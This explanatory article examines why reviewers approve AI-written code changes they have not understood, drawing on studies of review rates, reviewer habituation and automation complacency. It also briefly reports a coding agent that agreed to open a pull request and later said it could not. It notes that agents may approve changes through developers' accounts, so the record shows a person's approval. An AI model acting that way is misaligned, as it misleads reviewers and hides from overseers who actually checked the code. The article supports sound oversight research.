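# Rubber-stamping AI-generated changes in code review: why reviewers approve code they have not understood, and what teams can do

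## What does approving a code change assert, and when is it a rubber stamp?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes into use. Many companies and open-source projects do this, and a good number of them block a change until a reviewer approves it. An approval is a rubber stamp when the reviewer doesn't understand the change as well as others will infer from the approval. Programmers complained about rubber-stamping well before AI systems wrote any of their code. AI makes the problem worse because it can produce changes faster than colleagues can read them, and the person who submits such a change may not have understood it either.

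### One change, from diff to merge

Suppose an online shop charges its customers' cards through an outside payment provider. Connections drop, so the shop's server sometimes has to send a charge request more than once, and the code that handles these retries has become a mess. A developer asks an AI agent to rewrite it. The agent, a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, rewrites 600 lines across nine files.

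The developer puts the result up for review, which makes him the submitter, whether or not he wrote or understood any of it. He opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add these changes to the shared code, with a description of what they do and why. The agent wrote the description too, and it reads well. The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. Before she starts, a server has run the automated tests, which check whether the code still behaves as expected, and they all pass. She can comment on particular lines, and the submitter can reply or upload a new version. They may repeat this several times. When she is satisfied, she approves the change, traditionally by writing LGTM, for "looks good to me". The submitter then merges the change, and it becomes part of the code that everyone else builds on.

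*A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025, describes much the same sequence as the general workflow, though the details vary from place to place. Google, according to a book chapter it published on its own practice, asks for three kinds of approval. A peer checks that the code is correct and comprehensible, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees to have it there, and someone trained in the style of the programming language approves it. In most reviews, one person gives all three.

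The agent's rewrite can charge a customer twice. Every charge request carries an idempotency key, a string that lets the provider recognise a request it has already handled. If the provider charges the card but its reply never reaches the shop, the shop's server sends the request again. If the second request carries the same key as the first, the provider returns the earlier result without charging the card again. The old code made one key per purchase, but the new code makes the key inside the function that sends a single attempt, so every retry carries a new key and the provider treats it as a new purchase. The tests miss this because they run against a simulated provider that only fails before it charges the card.

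The reviewer reaches that function in the seventh file and does not see why the code builds the key there. But the code is tidy, the description, which is about making retries more robust, sounds sensible, and the tests pass, so she supposes there is a reason and approves the change.

### What review is for

The obvious purpose of code review is to find defects, and there is some evidence that it does. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. But the two groups of changes may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence of how much the reading itself reduces defects.

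Google's chapter ranks keeping code understandable above checking that it is correct, because people will read the code many more times than anyone writes it. The reviewer is usually the first person besides the author to try to follow the change, so her review tests whether others will be able to. Google therefore tells authors to treat every question about comprehension as valid. If a reviewer cannot see why the author did something, Google takes that as a sign that the code needs better structure or comments, even if it is correct. By that standard, the payment reviewer had already found a problem when she got stuck on the key, but she didn't report it.

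Review also spreads knowledge. The author learns from the reviewer's comments, and the reviewer learns what the system now does, so someone besides the author can repair it later. On some accounts, this is nearly the whole purpose of review. blog.glyph.im's *What Is Code Review For?* argues that review is not for catching bugs, because people tire, overlook what they are not looking for, and cannot concentrate for more than about 400 lines at a time. It argues that tests and other automatic checks should catch bugs, while reviewers should notice when the same kind of bug keeps getting past those checks, teach newcomers how the team works, and learn better ways of working from them.

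The point about fatigue is fair, and 600 lines is over the limit. But as a general rule, the argument relies heavily on the tests. An automatic check catches the double charge only if somebody has thought of the case where the card is charged but the reply doesn't arrive, and the person likely to think of that case is someone who understands how the key works.

The remaining purpose is to have a second person who will answer for the change. *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells* (Doğan and Tüzün, 2022) surveyed 32 experienced practitioners about bad reviewing habits. One said his company's rule is that reviewers should ask whether they would be comfortable owning the change and committing it under their own name.

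### What an approval tells people who were not there

Few teams write down what their approvals mean. The Linux kernel developers did so only after they had begun marking some changes with a "Reviewed-by" tag. Corbet (2007), in *RFC*, pointed out that nobody had discussed what the tag meant and that it had so far been of little use. He proposed a short statement for reviewers to affirm, and a lightly edited version is still in force in the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*.

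A reviewer who offers the tag states that she has carried out a technical review, has raised every problem, concern and question with the submitter, and is satisfied with the response. She also states that she believes the change is worthwhile and free of known issues that would argue against it. She does not guarantee that it will work. If the code changes substantially afterwards, the author is supposed to remove the tag.

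Under the disclaimer, a reviewer who studies the retry code carefully but misses the double charge has still signed truthfully. The reviewer in the example could not truthfully have made this statement, because it covers questions about the change and she kept hers to herself. She could not truthfully have given Google's shorter version either, since an engineer who marks a change LGTM is saying that "the code does what it says and that it is understandable".

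Other people rely on these statements, usually much later. When customers report double charges, the engineer on call, who gets the alarm when something breaks at night, searches the history for recent changes to payments. She finds the retry rewrite and sees that a colleague approved it. She may reasonably look elsewhere first, or she may wake the reviewer, who turns out to know no more about the key than she does.

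Auditors also read approvals. A shop that takes cards has to meet the card industry's security standard, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024) requires documented approval of each change by authorised parties. An assessor tests this by tracing recent changes to their paperwork. The retry change would pass that part of the test because its approval is recorded with a name and a date, but the tracing would not reveal that the reviewer had not understood the code.

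Approval also matters to outsiders who want to know whether they can trust a piece of software. The top level of SLSA's *Source* track, part of an industry standard on where software comes from, requires two trusted people to agree to the final version of every change to the protected code. An earlier text, SLSA's *source requirements*, said the reviewer had to be "able and encouraged to make an informed decision". The current text, under the same heading of informed review, instead requires the review tool to show clearly what accepting the change would do, which it can do even if the reviewer does not understand the change.

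Voss's *The Merge Is the Signature* describes three changes that the history records identically, as approved and merged. A reviewer followed the first through to its effects in production, another reviewer opened the second late in the afternoon and clicked approve, and an automatic rule merged the third without anyone looking at it.

### Telling a rubber stamp from other quick approvals

Review time and the number of comments are the easiest things to measure, but neither settles whether an approval is a rubber stamp. A reviewer can understand a corrected spelling mistake in five seconds. She may also have nothing to add to a good change, and the blog post *"LGTM" isn't automatically a bad code review comment* (2024) warns against writing needless comments to prove that one has looked, because they waste both people's time. A silent approval, meaning one with no written comment, may or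 may not be a rubber stamp. The payment reviewer, on the other hand, could have spent an hour on the diff and left eight comments about variable names. If she still did not know why the code builds the key where it does and approved without asking, her approval would be a rubber stamp, even if the key happened to be right.

How much understanding an approval implies depends on what the people relying on it have been led to expect, so a light review can be justified. At Google, for example, engineers use tools that make the same mechanical edit in hundreds of places, and a few designated reviewers may approve low-risk edits of this kind anywhere in the codebase. When such a change goes to an ordinary team, Google asks the team to raise only problems specific to its own code. The company has already reviewed the process that generates the edits, so a quick look at each one misleads nobody.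 This justification does not apply to the payment example, even though a machine wrote that change too. The agent wrote the retry code for one place and one purpose, and no earlier review covers the decision about the key.

Merging a change with no review is a different failing from rubber-stamping, because nobody has vouched for the change, and sometimes it is not a failing at all. Voss defends automatically merging small updates to outside libraries when the tests pass, because otherwise they often wait weeks for a person who would not have read them anyway. Such merges are objectionable only if the history makes it look as though someone judged the change.

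Approval by an AI reviewer should also be distinguished from approval by a person. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. It lets an organisation give an automated system a standing exception from the two-person rule, but this does not make the system a second person. The card industry is less strict. According to the guidance on WithPCI, a website that reproduces the industry's standard, code review may be manual, automated or both. An AI reviewer can be a useful check, and if the history clearly shows that software gave the approval, later readers will not mistake it for a person's. The record becomes misleading when a person approves a change based on the AI's verdict and the record names only the person.

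### The habit before AI

Rubber stamps are hard to count because the definition depends on the reviewer's state of mind, a problem Doğan and Tüzün encountered. All 32 practitioners they asked accepted the description of an "LGTM review", in which a lax reviewer approves straight away. Of these, 31 rated its seriousness at least three out of five, and 15 gave three or more for how often they came across it. Most worked at large, well-known software companies and all came from the researchers' own contacts, so their ratings are not an estimate for the industry.

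The researchers then counted bad habits in 226,292 reviews from eight open-source projects, but left this one out. A practitioner had objected that he sometimes finds nothing wrong with a change and approves it at once, and that the definition would wrongly include such approvals. They could count missing reviews, and found that in about 35% of cases the change had gone in with no review or with its own author as the only reviewer.

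In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) sorted pull requests from five large projects by whether the review contained any comments, then read reviews by hand to see which looked superficial. Voss correctly reports from this study that 64.7% of pull requests went through without a review comment, but it is a mistake to quote that figure as the share of rubber stamps. The hand-check found superficial review 3.5 times as often where there were no comments. Silence is therefore a warning sign, but the ratio doesn't show how many of the silent approvals were bad. The hand-check also relied on outsiders judging each review from its record, which contains very little when nobody commented.

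Gön and colleagues also found that pull requests with comment-free reviews tended to collect more late commits, meaning edits made after the reviewer had approved. Reviewers often approve on the understanding that the author will make a few small fixes first, but they normally write those fixes down, so their reviews would not be comment-free. The late edits therefore look more like changes beyond what the reviewer approved, which SLSA's rule about the final version forbids at its top level.

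However, the researchers found no significant difference in how often the associated issues (the bug reports and tasks behind the changes) were reopened. Reopening is a coarse measure, since a double charge might be filed as a new report instead. Still, if most silent approvals were careless and carelessness usually did harm, the reopening rates should have differed. Many of the silent approvals were probably ordinary approvals of sound code.

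### What AI adds

Voss grants that people wrote much of the code in those five projects. When a reviewer approved a colleague's change with little scrutiny, the colleague normally knew why the code was written that way. The reviewer could ask, and even if she didn't, the on-call engineer could months later. Two-person rules implicitly depend on this. SLSA counts the person who uploads a change as one of the two who agree to it, which is sensible if the uploader wrote the change.

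That no longer follows with an AI-written change, a pull request whose code mostly came from an AI system. ezyang, the author of *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, both submits and reviews such changes to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The most trivial case the post mentions is that the engineer may not have read what the model produced. The submitter of the retry rewrite may have read it and still not know why the key moved. If the reviewer asks him, he can put her question to the agent and pass back its answer, which may be as fluent as the description was.

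Voss thinks reviewers of generated code also lose clues about where the author's attention lapsed. When they read a colleague's code, they reconstruct what the colleague was thinking, and a vague name or a forgotten case shows them where he stopped paying attention. Generated code looks equally careful throughout, so it lacks these clues. This is an experienced programmer's impression and has not been measured, but it fits the payment example, where the faulty function looks as sound as the rest.

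Submitters can still understand the changes they send for review. When a model proposes a fix that ezyang does not understand, or that looks hard to understand, ezyang tells it to try another way until the diff is obviously correct, and only then shows it to another person. ezyang's reasoning is that generating code now takes so little effort that reviewers can expect more of submitters. A submitter who worked this way would have stopped at the key before the reviewer had to decide whether to ask.

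## Is human scrutiny of AI-written changes falling?

Human scrutiny of AI-written changes is falling by some measures and rising by others. On GitHub, far fewer AI-written changes are now merged without human review than in mid-2025. But reviewers write fewer comments per line of code than they did before coding agents spread, and between January and July 2025, people who reviewed many AI-written changes became more likely to approve them. These reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents' code may have improved enough to justify more approvals. The studies of review records don't show which, because they did not measure code quality.

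### How many changes people visibly review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked for human reviewers on 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. They found none on 84% of them, because 20,621 had no recorded review and another 7,625 had review comments only from AI agents.

That leaves 12,975 pull requests with some kind of review. Agents alone reviewed 58.8% of these, people alone reviewed 10.1%, and both reviewed 31.1%. The 31.1% comes from the paper's counts. Its text gives 40.34% instead, but that would make the three shares add up to 109%.

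The 84% may include changes that someone read. Duma and colleagues could not distinguish a silent approval from no review, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. If the reviewer of the payment code left no comment, her approval would not appear in their figures.

AI-written and human-written changes lack visible review about equally often. In projects where the researchers could compare the two, 69.9% of AI-written changes and 69.2% of human-written ones showed no human involvement. The comments differed more, with instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, making up 26% of human comments on AI-written changes but 2% on human-written ones. Excluding these and commands to other automated tools, AI-written changes received about 0.43 human comments each, and human-written ones about 0.74. The remaining comments still include remarks like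 "thanks" and "lgtm", and the researchers did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so the gap is only a rough sign that people evaluate AI-written changes less.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied merged pull requests in 2,135 code repositories, mostly from organisations that develop AI, excluding 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk. From October 2025 to June 2026, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but this gap disappears if projects are given more weight for having more regular contributors rather than more pull requests.

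Much of the gap between 80% and the figures of Duma and colleagues is probably because Bodkin and colleagues count an approval without comment as a review. Only 20% to 26% of the changes in their study had an inline comment, meaning one attached to specific lines of the diff. The two studies cover different projects, but together they suggest that people approve most merged changes and comment on a minority.

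When reviewers do comment, the conversation tends to be longer if an agent wrote the code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared inline conversations in 300 GitHub projects and counted 11.8% more comments per conversation on AI-written code. The count leaves out changes nobody commented on and includes the agent's replies, so it doesn't show that AI-written code gets 11.8% more scrutiny. In one of their examples, a 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asks an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request, and the agent agrees. When the reviewer later asks where the pull request is, the agent replies that it can't create one.

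The same study found that reviewers ask agents fewer questions. Requests for clarification, such as asking why the author did something, made up 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on human-written code and 17% on AI-written code. The payment reviewer needed to write this kind of comment. Reviewers may understand AI-written code better, or they may see little point in asking an agent for its reasons. Zhong and colleagues did not test either explanation.

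### Reviewers approved more as they saw more

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time to see whether individual reviewers had changed, which none of the figures above shows. It covers the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests in AIDev, the collection of agents' pull requests that Duma and colleagues also used. These people submitted 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025.

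On GitHub, a reviewer marks each review as an approval, a request for changes or a comment. Yu and colleagues define the approval rate as the share of reviews marked as approvals. A reviewer who comments on a change and then approves it in a second review has an approval rate of 50%, even though the change passed review.

The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. The rise is nearly the same when every reviewer is given equal weight, so it was not caused by a few very active people.

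They also divided the reviews into ten equal groups, or deciles, by how far along each reviewer was. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first decile to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

The approval rate rises 14.5 percentage points from the first decile to the last, more than twice the 6.7-point rise between the halves, but both figures describe the same trend. Each half averages over about five deciles, which hides the extremes. The approval rate averages 29.3% over the first five deciles and 36.7% over the last five, close to the rates the researchers found by splitting the reviews in two. Even if approval had risen by the same amount at every step, the averages of the two halves would be five steps apart and the end deciles nine, so the gap between the end deciles would be almost twice as large. The 14.5-point figure also depends on only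 about 1,100 reviews at each end. The 6.7-point figure better describes the change in a typical reviewer.

Reviewers also wrote less. Inline comments fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first decile to 0.79 in the last, and the number of words fell by about a quarter. The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it does not show that people read for longer.

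To see whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, the researchers collected reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, 37.8% of reviews of human-written changes were approvals, compared with 30.7% for AI-written changes. By June, the approval share for human-written changes had dropped to 29.1%, about ten points below the share for AI-written changes. It dropped again in July, but that month's sample contained only 207 reviews of human-written changes.

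The rise was clearest for GitHub's own agent, Copilot, at 9.1 points. The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were smaller and could be due to chance. Among people who reviewed more than one agent's work, the rise was nine or ten points for Copilot, Devin and Codex. The change may therefore have been in the reviewers rather than in one particular agent, but this comparison included very few people. A follow-up in September 2026 reuses the same reviews, so it is not an independent replication.

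### Habituation or deserved trust?

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers scrutinize changes less after repeatedly seeing similar ones. For example, a reviewer who has approved twenty of an agent's changes without a problem might read the twenty-first less closely.

But the later changes may have been better than the earlier ones. All four agents received updates during 2025, and the people using them may have learned which tasks to give them and how to describe what they wanted. If the changes did improve, a reviewer who approved more of them was responding sensibly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, and none of their checks makes up for this.

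AI-written changes did not get smaller over the period, so reviewers were not approving more because there was less to read. But change size gives little evidence of whether the code was correct. The comparison with human-written changes gives little evidence of this either, because better agents would also raise approval of AI-written changes without affecting approval of human-written ones.

The researchers then tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the date, reasoning that any improvement in the agents would follow the date. They found that approval tracked experience. However, each reviewer's experience also increases over time, and the researchers ran the calculation separately for each reviewer. The median reviewer had 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating experience from the date.

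Reviewers commented less, and those whose approval rate rose most tended to be those whose commenting fell most, with a correlation of −0.56. The paper's main argument is that well-founded trust in the agents doesn't explain this by itself, because reviewers with such trust would approve more often but still inspect the code as closely as before.

This correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. A reviewer who finds a problem normally comments on it, so approvals tend to contain fewer comments than other reviews. Anything that raises the share of approvals will therefore lower the average number of comments, even if reviewers read just as carefully.

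The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the decline in inline comments comes from the shift towards approval. In the first decile, 72.1% of reviews were not approvals. If those reviews contained all the inline comments, they averaged 1.40 each. In the last decile, 57.6% of reviews were not approvals, so the same rate would give an overall average of 0.81 comments per review, close to the actual 0.79. The shift would therefore explain nearly the whole decline if approvals contained no inline comments, but only about two fifths if they contained half as many as other reviews. The rest might reflect less careful reading, or changes with fewer problems to comment on.

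The share of faults that reviewers miss would be a more useful measure than the approval rate. Suppose an agent used to introduce ten faults per hundred changes and reviewers caught seven. The agent improves and now introduces four, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch only 40% of them. On average, 2.4 faults get through instead of three, so the software is better off even though scrutiny has dropped a lot. If the agent had not improved, the same relaxed reviewers would let six through. The approval rate can rise in the same way in both cases.

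In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones and were more likely to withhold approval if they remained uncertain. These self-reports may differ from what reviewers do when tired. They do fit the behaviour that Yu and colleagues recorded, in which reviewers at first approved AI-written changes less often than human-written ones, though reviewers who start out wary could still relax later.

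### Missing the rare fault

The best reason to take habituation seriously comes from psychology, where researchers have planted failures and counted how many of them people miss. One form of the problem is called automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring the tendency, defines it as checking an automated system less often than one should while monitoring it, which makes performance worse.

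*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such complacency makes people worse at monitoring automation. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions in a flight simulation, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. They were supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one.

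The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task: people then detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was steady or varied. Code reviewers are usually in the riskier position because they fit reviews around their own work. However, the experiment compared steady with varying reliability, and some of the steady automation was consistently poor, so the result does not by itself show that people miss more failures when automation is better.

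*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often, although they still did worse than people working without automation. Older research has examined vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a paper on how people lose track of the automated systems they supervise, cites several studies in which people got worse at noticing rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watched.

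If this rare-fault effect carries over to code review, the habituation and deserved-trust explanations can both be right. As an agent improves, reviewers correctly approve more of its changes, but they also become more likely to miss the remaining faults because they see so few. They would be more likely to miss the double charge in the payment code, for example, if the agent's last fifty changes had been fine.

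These experiments make habituation plausible in code review, but they don't measure how large it is there. Watching a simulated control panel for half an hour is very different from reading one diff today and another tomorrow. A reviewer also has to work out whether something is wrong, while a pilot may only need to look at the right gauge. On the other hand, reviewers who miss a fault may not hear about it for months, if ever, so they have less chance to notice that they have become careless.

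### Fewer changes go in with no review

The repository study in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of AI-written changes had become more common, which seems to contradict all this. It covered 2,860 GitHub projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests. The share of merged AI-written changes that had received no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, while the share for human-written changes stayed near 14%.

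AI-written changes also began to take longer to merge. The median time rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, though human-written changes still took longer, at about eight hours. Among projects that merged anything unreviewed, 69% of AI-written changes to tests went in without review, compared with 25% of AI-written bug fixes, so people were apparently choosing which changes to review rather than abandoning review altogether.

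The finding from Agarwal and colleagues is compatible with habituation, although they present it as the opposite. Yu and colleagues started from reviews, so their study could not include changes that nobody reviewed. Their data also end in July 2025, when the fall in unreviewed changes was only beginning. A project may well start reviewing every AI-written change while its regular reviewers become quicker to approve. The 84% from Duma and colleagues, whose data come from the same collection as the habituation study, also reflects this early period, when many projects were still merging agents' work unchecked.

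There is a further difficulty in deciding who counts as a reviewer. In many cases the only person who looked at an AI-written change was the developer who had asked the agent for it. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who took part in the review of merged changes in each project and then averaged across projects:

| People involved in the review | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
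| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share with nobody involved is higher here than the 12% above because these averages cover the whole period and give a small project as much weight as a large one.

Whether AI-written changes get less independent review than human-written ones depends on who counts as the author. If the author is the developer who invoked the agent, review is independent only when somebody else took part, which happened for 25.4% of AI-written changes and 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent is the author, the developer's review also counts as independent, and the share for AI-written changes in the same records rises to 65.5%.

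The lower figure seems better for judging whether a second person has checked the code. The developer in the payment example chose the task and wanted it finished. He may have read the diff carefully, but if he also approved it, only one person would have agreed to it.

By that standard, review has improved since mid-2025, but less than it first appears. Agarwal and colleagues found that review by only the developer who invoked the AI became just modestly less common. Most of the improvement came from projects that had reviewed nothing and began to review some changes, and less came from additional people joining reviews.

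### Fewer comments and more silent approvals

More recent data suggest that even when people do review changes, they comment less. Bodkin and colleagues compared late 2025 and the first half of 2026 with the first three months of 2024, when they could not detect any use of coding agents. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four inline comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate for AI-written changes was 36% of that.

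For changes with no detected AI use, it had fallen almost as far, to 46%. Some of these were probably AI-written too, because the researchers could detect AI use only if the tool had left a mark, such as a line in the commit message naming it, and many tools leave none. Another possible reason is that reviewers had much more code to get through. A rate per line will also fall if changes contain more repetitive or generated code, which needs few comments, and Bodkin and colleagues did not exclude generated files. The decline is large, but it is not a direct measure of attention.

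Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 public projects and reports that 62% of approvals were silent. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people on code changes before they approve them, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that reviewers approve code they have not understood. It did exclude trivial changes, and it acknowledges that some of the silent approvers may have discussed the code elsewhere.

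Reviewsaur also compared 41 projects with their own past. It reports that silent approvals barely changed between 2019 and 2022, then rose by 8.4 percentage points by 2026, which it takes as a sign that AI is involved. But its chart for the same projects shows silent approvals falling 6.6 points, from 56.6% in 2019 to 50% in 2022, then rising 13.8 points to 63.8% in 2026. Most likely, one calculation uses the typical change within a project and the other uses the typical level across projects. Both show a rise after 2022, but the earlier period looks less stable than the company reports. The figures also cover all code, because 87% of the projects had files for AI tools and there was no good comparison group without them.

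Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) is useful mainly because it covers work inside companies, which the GitHub studies cannot. Faros runs a platform that collects data from engineering teams, and the report covers 22,000 developers. It found that 31% more pull requests were merging without any review. If that figure refers to the number of such pull requests, their share may not have grown, since completed tasks rose by 34% in the same data.

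### What repository records cannot show

If the payment reviewer approved the change without commenting, these studies would record her approval differently. Duma and colleagues would record no human review, while Bodkin and colleagues would record that a person reviewed it. Yu and colleagues would count one approval and no comments, and Reviewsaur would count one silent approval. None of the studies could record whether she understood the code.

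The records also miss review that happens outside the pull request. A developer may read an agent's work line by line in an editor before opening a pull request, or two colleagues may discuss it at a desk. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) collected 44 documents that took a position on the future of pull requests, and 11 of them proposed replacing pull requests with another unit of work. A project that did this would no longer appear in studies of pull requests, however carefully it reviewed its code.

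It is also becoming harder to tell who reviewed a change. Duma and colleagues had to remove 588 comments on AI-written changes because they came from automated accounts but were labeled as human in the data. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents and human accounts, cites GitHub's decision to let Copilot approve pull requests since September 2026. Approvals under Copilot's own name are easy to exclude, but if an agent approves a change through a developer's account, the record will show the developer's name and a study will count the approval as human.

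## Why does AI-written code seem understood when it is not?

AI-written code can seem understood because it reads well and has a sensible description. A reviewer can confirm that the code fits the description without working out whether it is right. Programmers have described this happening with AI-written changes, and psychologists have found that people generally overestimate their understanding of how things work. Experiments with programmers support parts of this explanation, but they mostly measured what people decided, not whether they were mistaken about their own understanding.

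A reviewer who does not understand a change may not realize it. The payment reviewer did, at least for a moment, because she could not see why the code builds the idempotency key where it does, though she kept the question to herself. Suppose a colleague had reviewed the change instead. He reads the same function, sees that every charge request carries a key, remembers that payment requests need one, and moves on. He has no questions about the code and, if asked, would say that he understood it.

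### How reviewers come to feel that a change makes sense

In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud during 25 real reviews. They describe understanding a change as building a mental model with three layers. The specification is what the change is supposed to achieve, and the implementation is what the code does. The annotation layer connects the two, so the reviewer knows which code meets which goal.

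For the retry code, an accurate specification would be that the shop charges each purchase once, even if the connection drops. An accurate implementation layer would include that the code makes a new key for every attempt. Anyone who tried to connect the two would find that they conflict. The colleague's versions are vaguer. He thinks the goal is to make retries more robust, because that is what the description is about, and he has seen that every request carries a key. These beliefs fit together, so he has no reason to think anything is missing.

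Reviewers usually form an idea of the change before they read the code. In 23 of the 25 reviews, they began by gathering context, and in 21 they used the pull request's title and description. They then compared the code with what they expected. One reviewer approved a change after saying it was "pretty much what I expected to see".

This is an efficient way to review if the expectation comes from a reliable source, and several of the reviewers stressed the value of agreeing on a solution with the author beforehand. But the agent wrote both the retry code and its description. If the description doesn't mention that the key has moved, the colleague won't find the fault by comparing the two.

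Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers' mental models were correct, so we can't tell from their study how often reviewers misread a change that seems to make sense. They did find that some reviewers chose not to understand a change fully. One said that he relied on the automated tests when a pull request was really big, and another read only part of a change because the whole was too much to hold in mind. Unlike the colleague, who thinks he has left nothing out, these reviewers knew what they had skipped.

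### Polished code may get less attention

Agarwal and colleagues, whose figures on unreviewed changes appeared earlier, also proposed a theory of how AI affects code review. They sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and forum threads from 2025 and 2026, used a language model to label the claims in them, and then built the theory largely by hand. The theory, which they have not tested, has 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. It reflects what practitioners believe, and people who write publicly about AI tools tend to be early adopters or have something to sell.

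One factor is surface plausibility, meaning that code reads as clean and idiomatic whether or not it is correct. According to the theory, reviewers read such code less closely, so they miss more faults. They also approve it sooner, but only because they are reading less closely.

The habit probably comes from reading code written by people, where tidiness is some sign that the programmer also took care over the difficult cases. Generated code, as Voss noted, looks equally careful throughout. The colleague can tell from the short function and sensibly named key that the retry rewrite is easy to read, but not how many keys one purchase should have.

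In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs in which GitHub's Copilot had written faulty code. Eleven of them praised the code's style and readability, and some said it was better than what people write. Several also thought Copilot was more likely than a person to get the logic wrong. The faults included a constructor that gave a lion feathers, which is easy to spot. Better models presumably make fewer mistakes like that, so a larger share of their remaining faults would look reasonable.

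A survey of developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) supports the link between polish and attention, although it covers code they generate for themselves, not code they review for others. Only a quarter of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. The more carefully people said they read, the less often they accepted code because it "looks right" (correlation −0.68). Those who accepted code on its looks also reported more subtle bugs discovered later (correlation 0.66).

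These correlations are strong for a survey, but they don't establish what causes what. People who use AI heavily have more chances to accept bad code, and may also have less time to read each piece. People who remember accepting bad code may also rate themselves as careless readers. Of the respondents, 99.1% had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions to a programming puzzle, some with explanatory comments and some without, and measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled them. The comments significantly influenced how much of the code people adopted, regardless of their expertise. Comments do not affect what a program does, so in that sense people were responding to the code's appearance. However, comments can help a reader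 understand code, and adopting more of a correct solution is not a mistake.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 79 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written patches for each of four real security flaws in open-source software. Participants knew before choosing that both patches had passed the relevant tests.

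At the end, 86% of participants agreed that readability had influenced their decisions, and 82% agreed that comments had. Participants also rated their understanding of how each patch removed the flaw. When they rated one patch a point higher than the other on a five-point scale, the odds that they would choose it were about two and a half times as high, after allowing for their other ratings. The researchers did not check whether people who felt they understood a patch really did.

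The professionals mentioned ease of understanding in 43% of their explanations and security in 27%, while the students mentioned security more often. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because the patches had passed their tests. Similarly, if the colleague reviewing the payment code takes the passing tests as proof that it works, he only has to judge whether it is well written.

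But a few participants who noticed a conflict between readability and safety chose the patch with stricter checks, even though they found the other easier to follow. Polish mattered less once they had seen a specific reason for concern. Agarwal and colleagues' theory allows for this by including scepticism, which makes reviewers read more closely and catch more but slows them down.

### Code that nobody intended

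The second relevant factor in the theory is lost intent. An agent may write a line that no person had a reason for, so a reviewer cannot judge whether the reason is good or whether the line does what its author wanted.

Agarwal and colleagues propose that a missing intention harms review in three ways. Reviewers work more slowly because they have to reconstruct what the code is for. They also miss more faults, even when paying full attention, because they have lost the standard for judging whether the code is correct. Some find the work so draining that they become less willing to do it. Closer reading might therefore keep reviewers from being misled by code that looks plausible, but it would not by itself supply the missing intention.

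Reviewers may also imagine a reason that never existed. In one of the programs that Tang and colleagues used, Copilot had written the numbers 1, 2 and 3 directly into code that was supposed to work out a path. One confused participant thought the numbers must have some special meaning, but Copilot had copied them from the example output. The payment reviewer similarly assumed there was a reason for building the key in a new place. That is often a sensible guess when a human wrote the code, but here it let her stop wondering about the key without learning anything about it.

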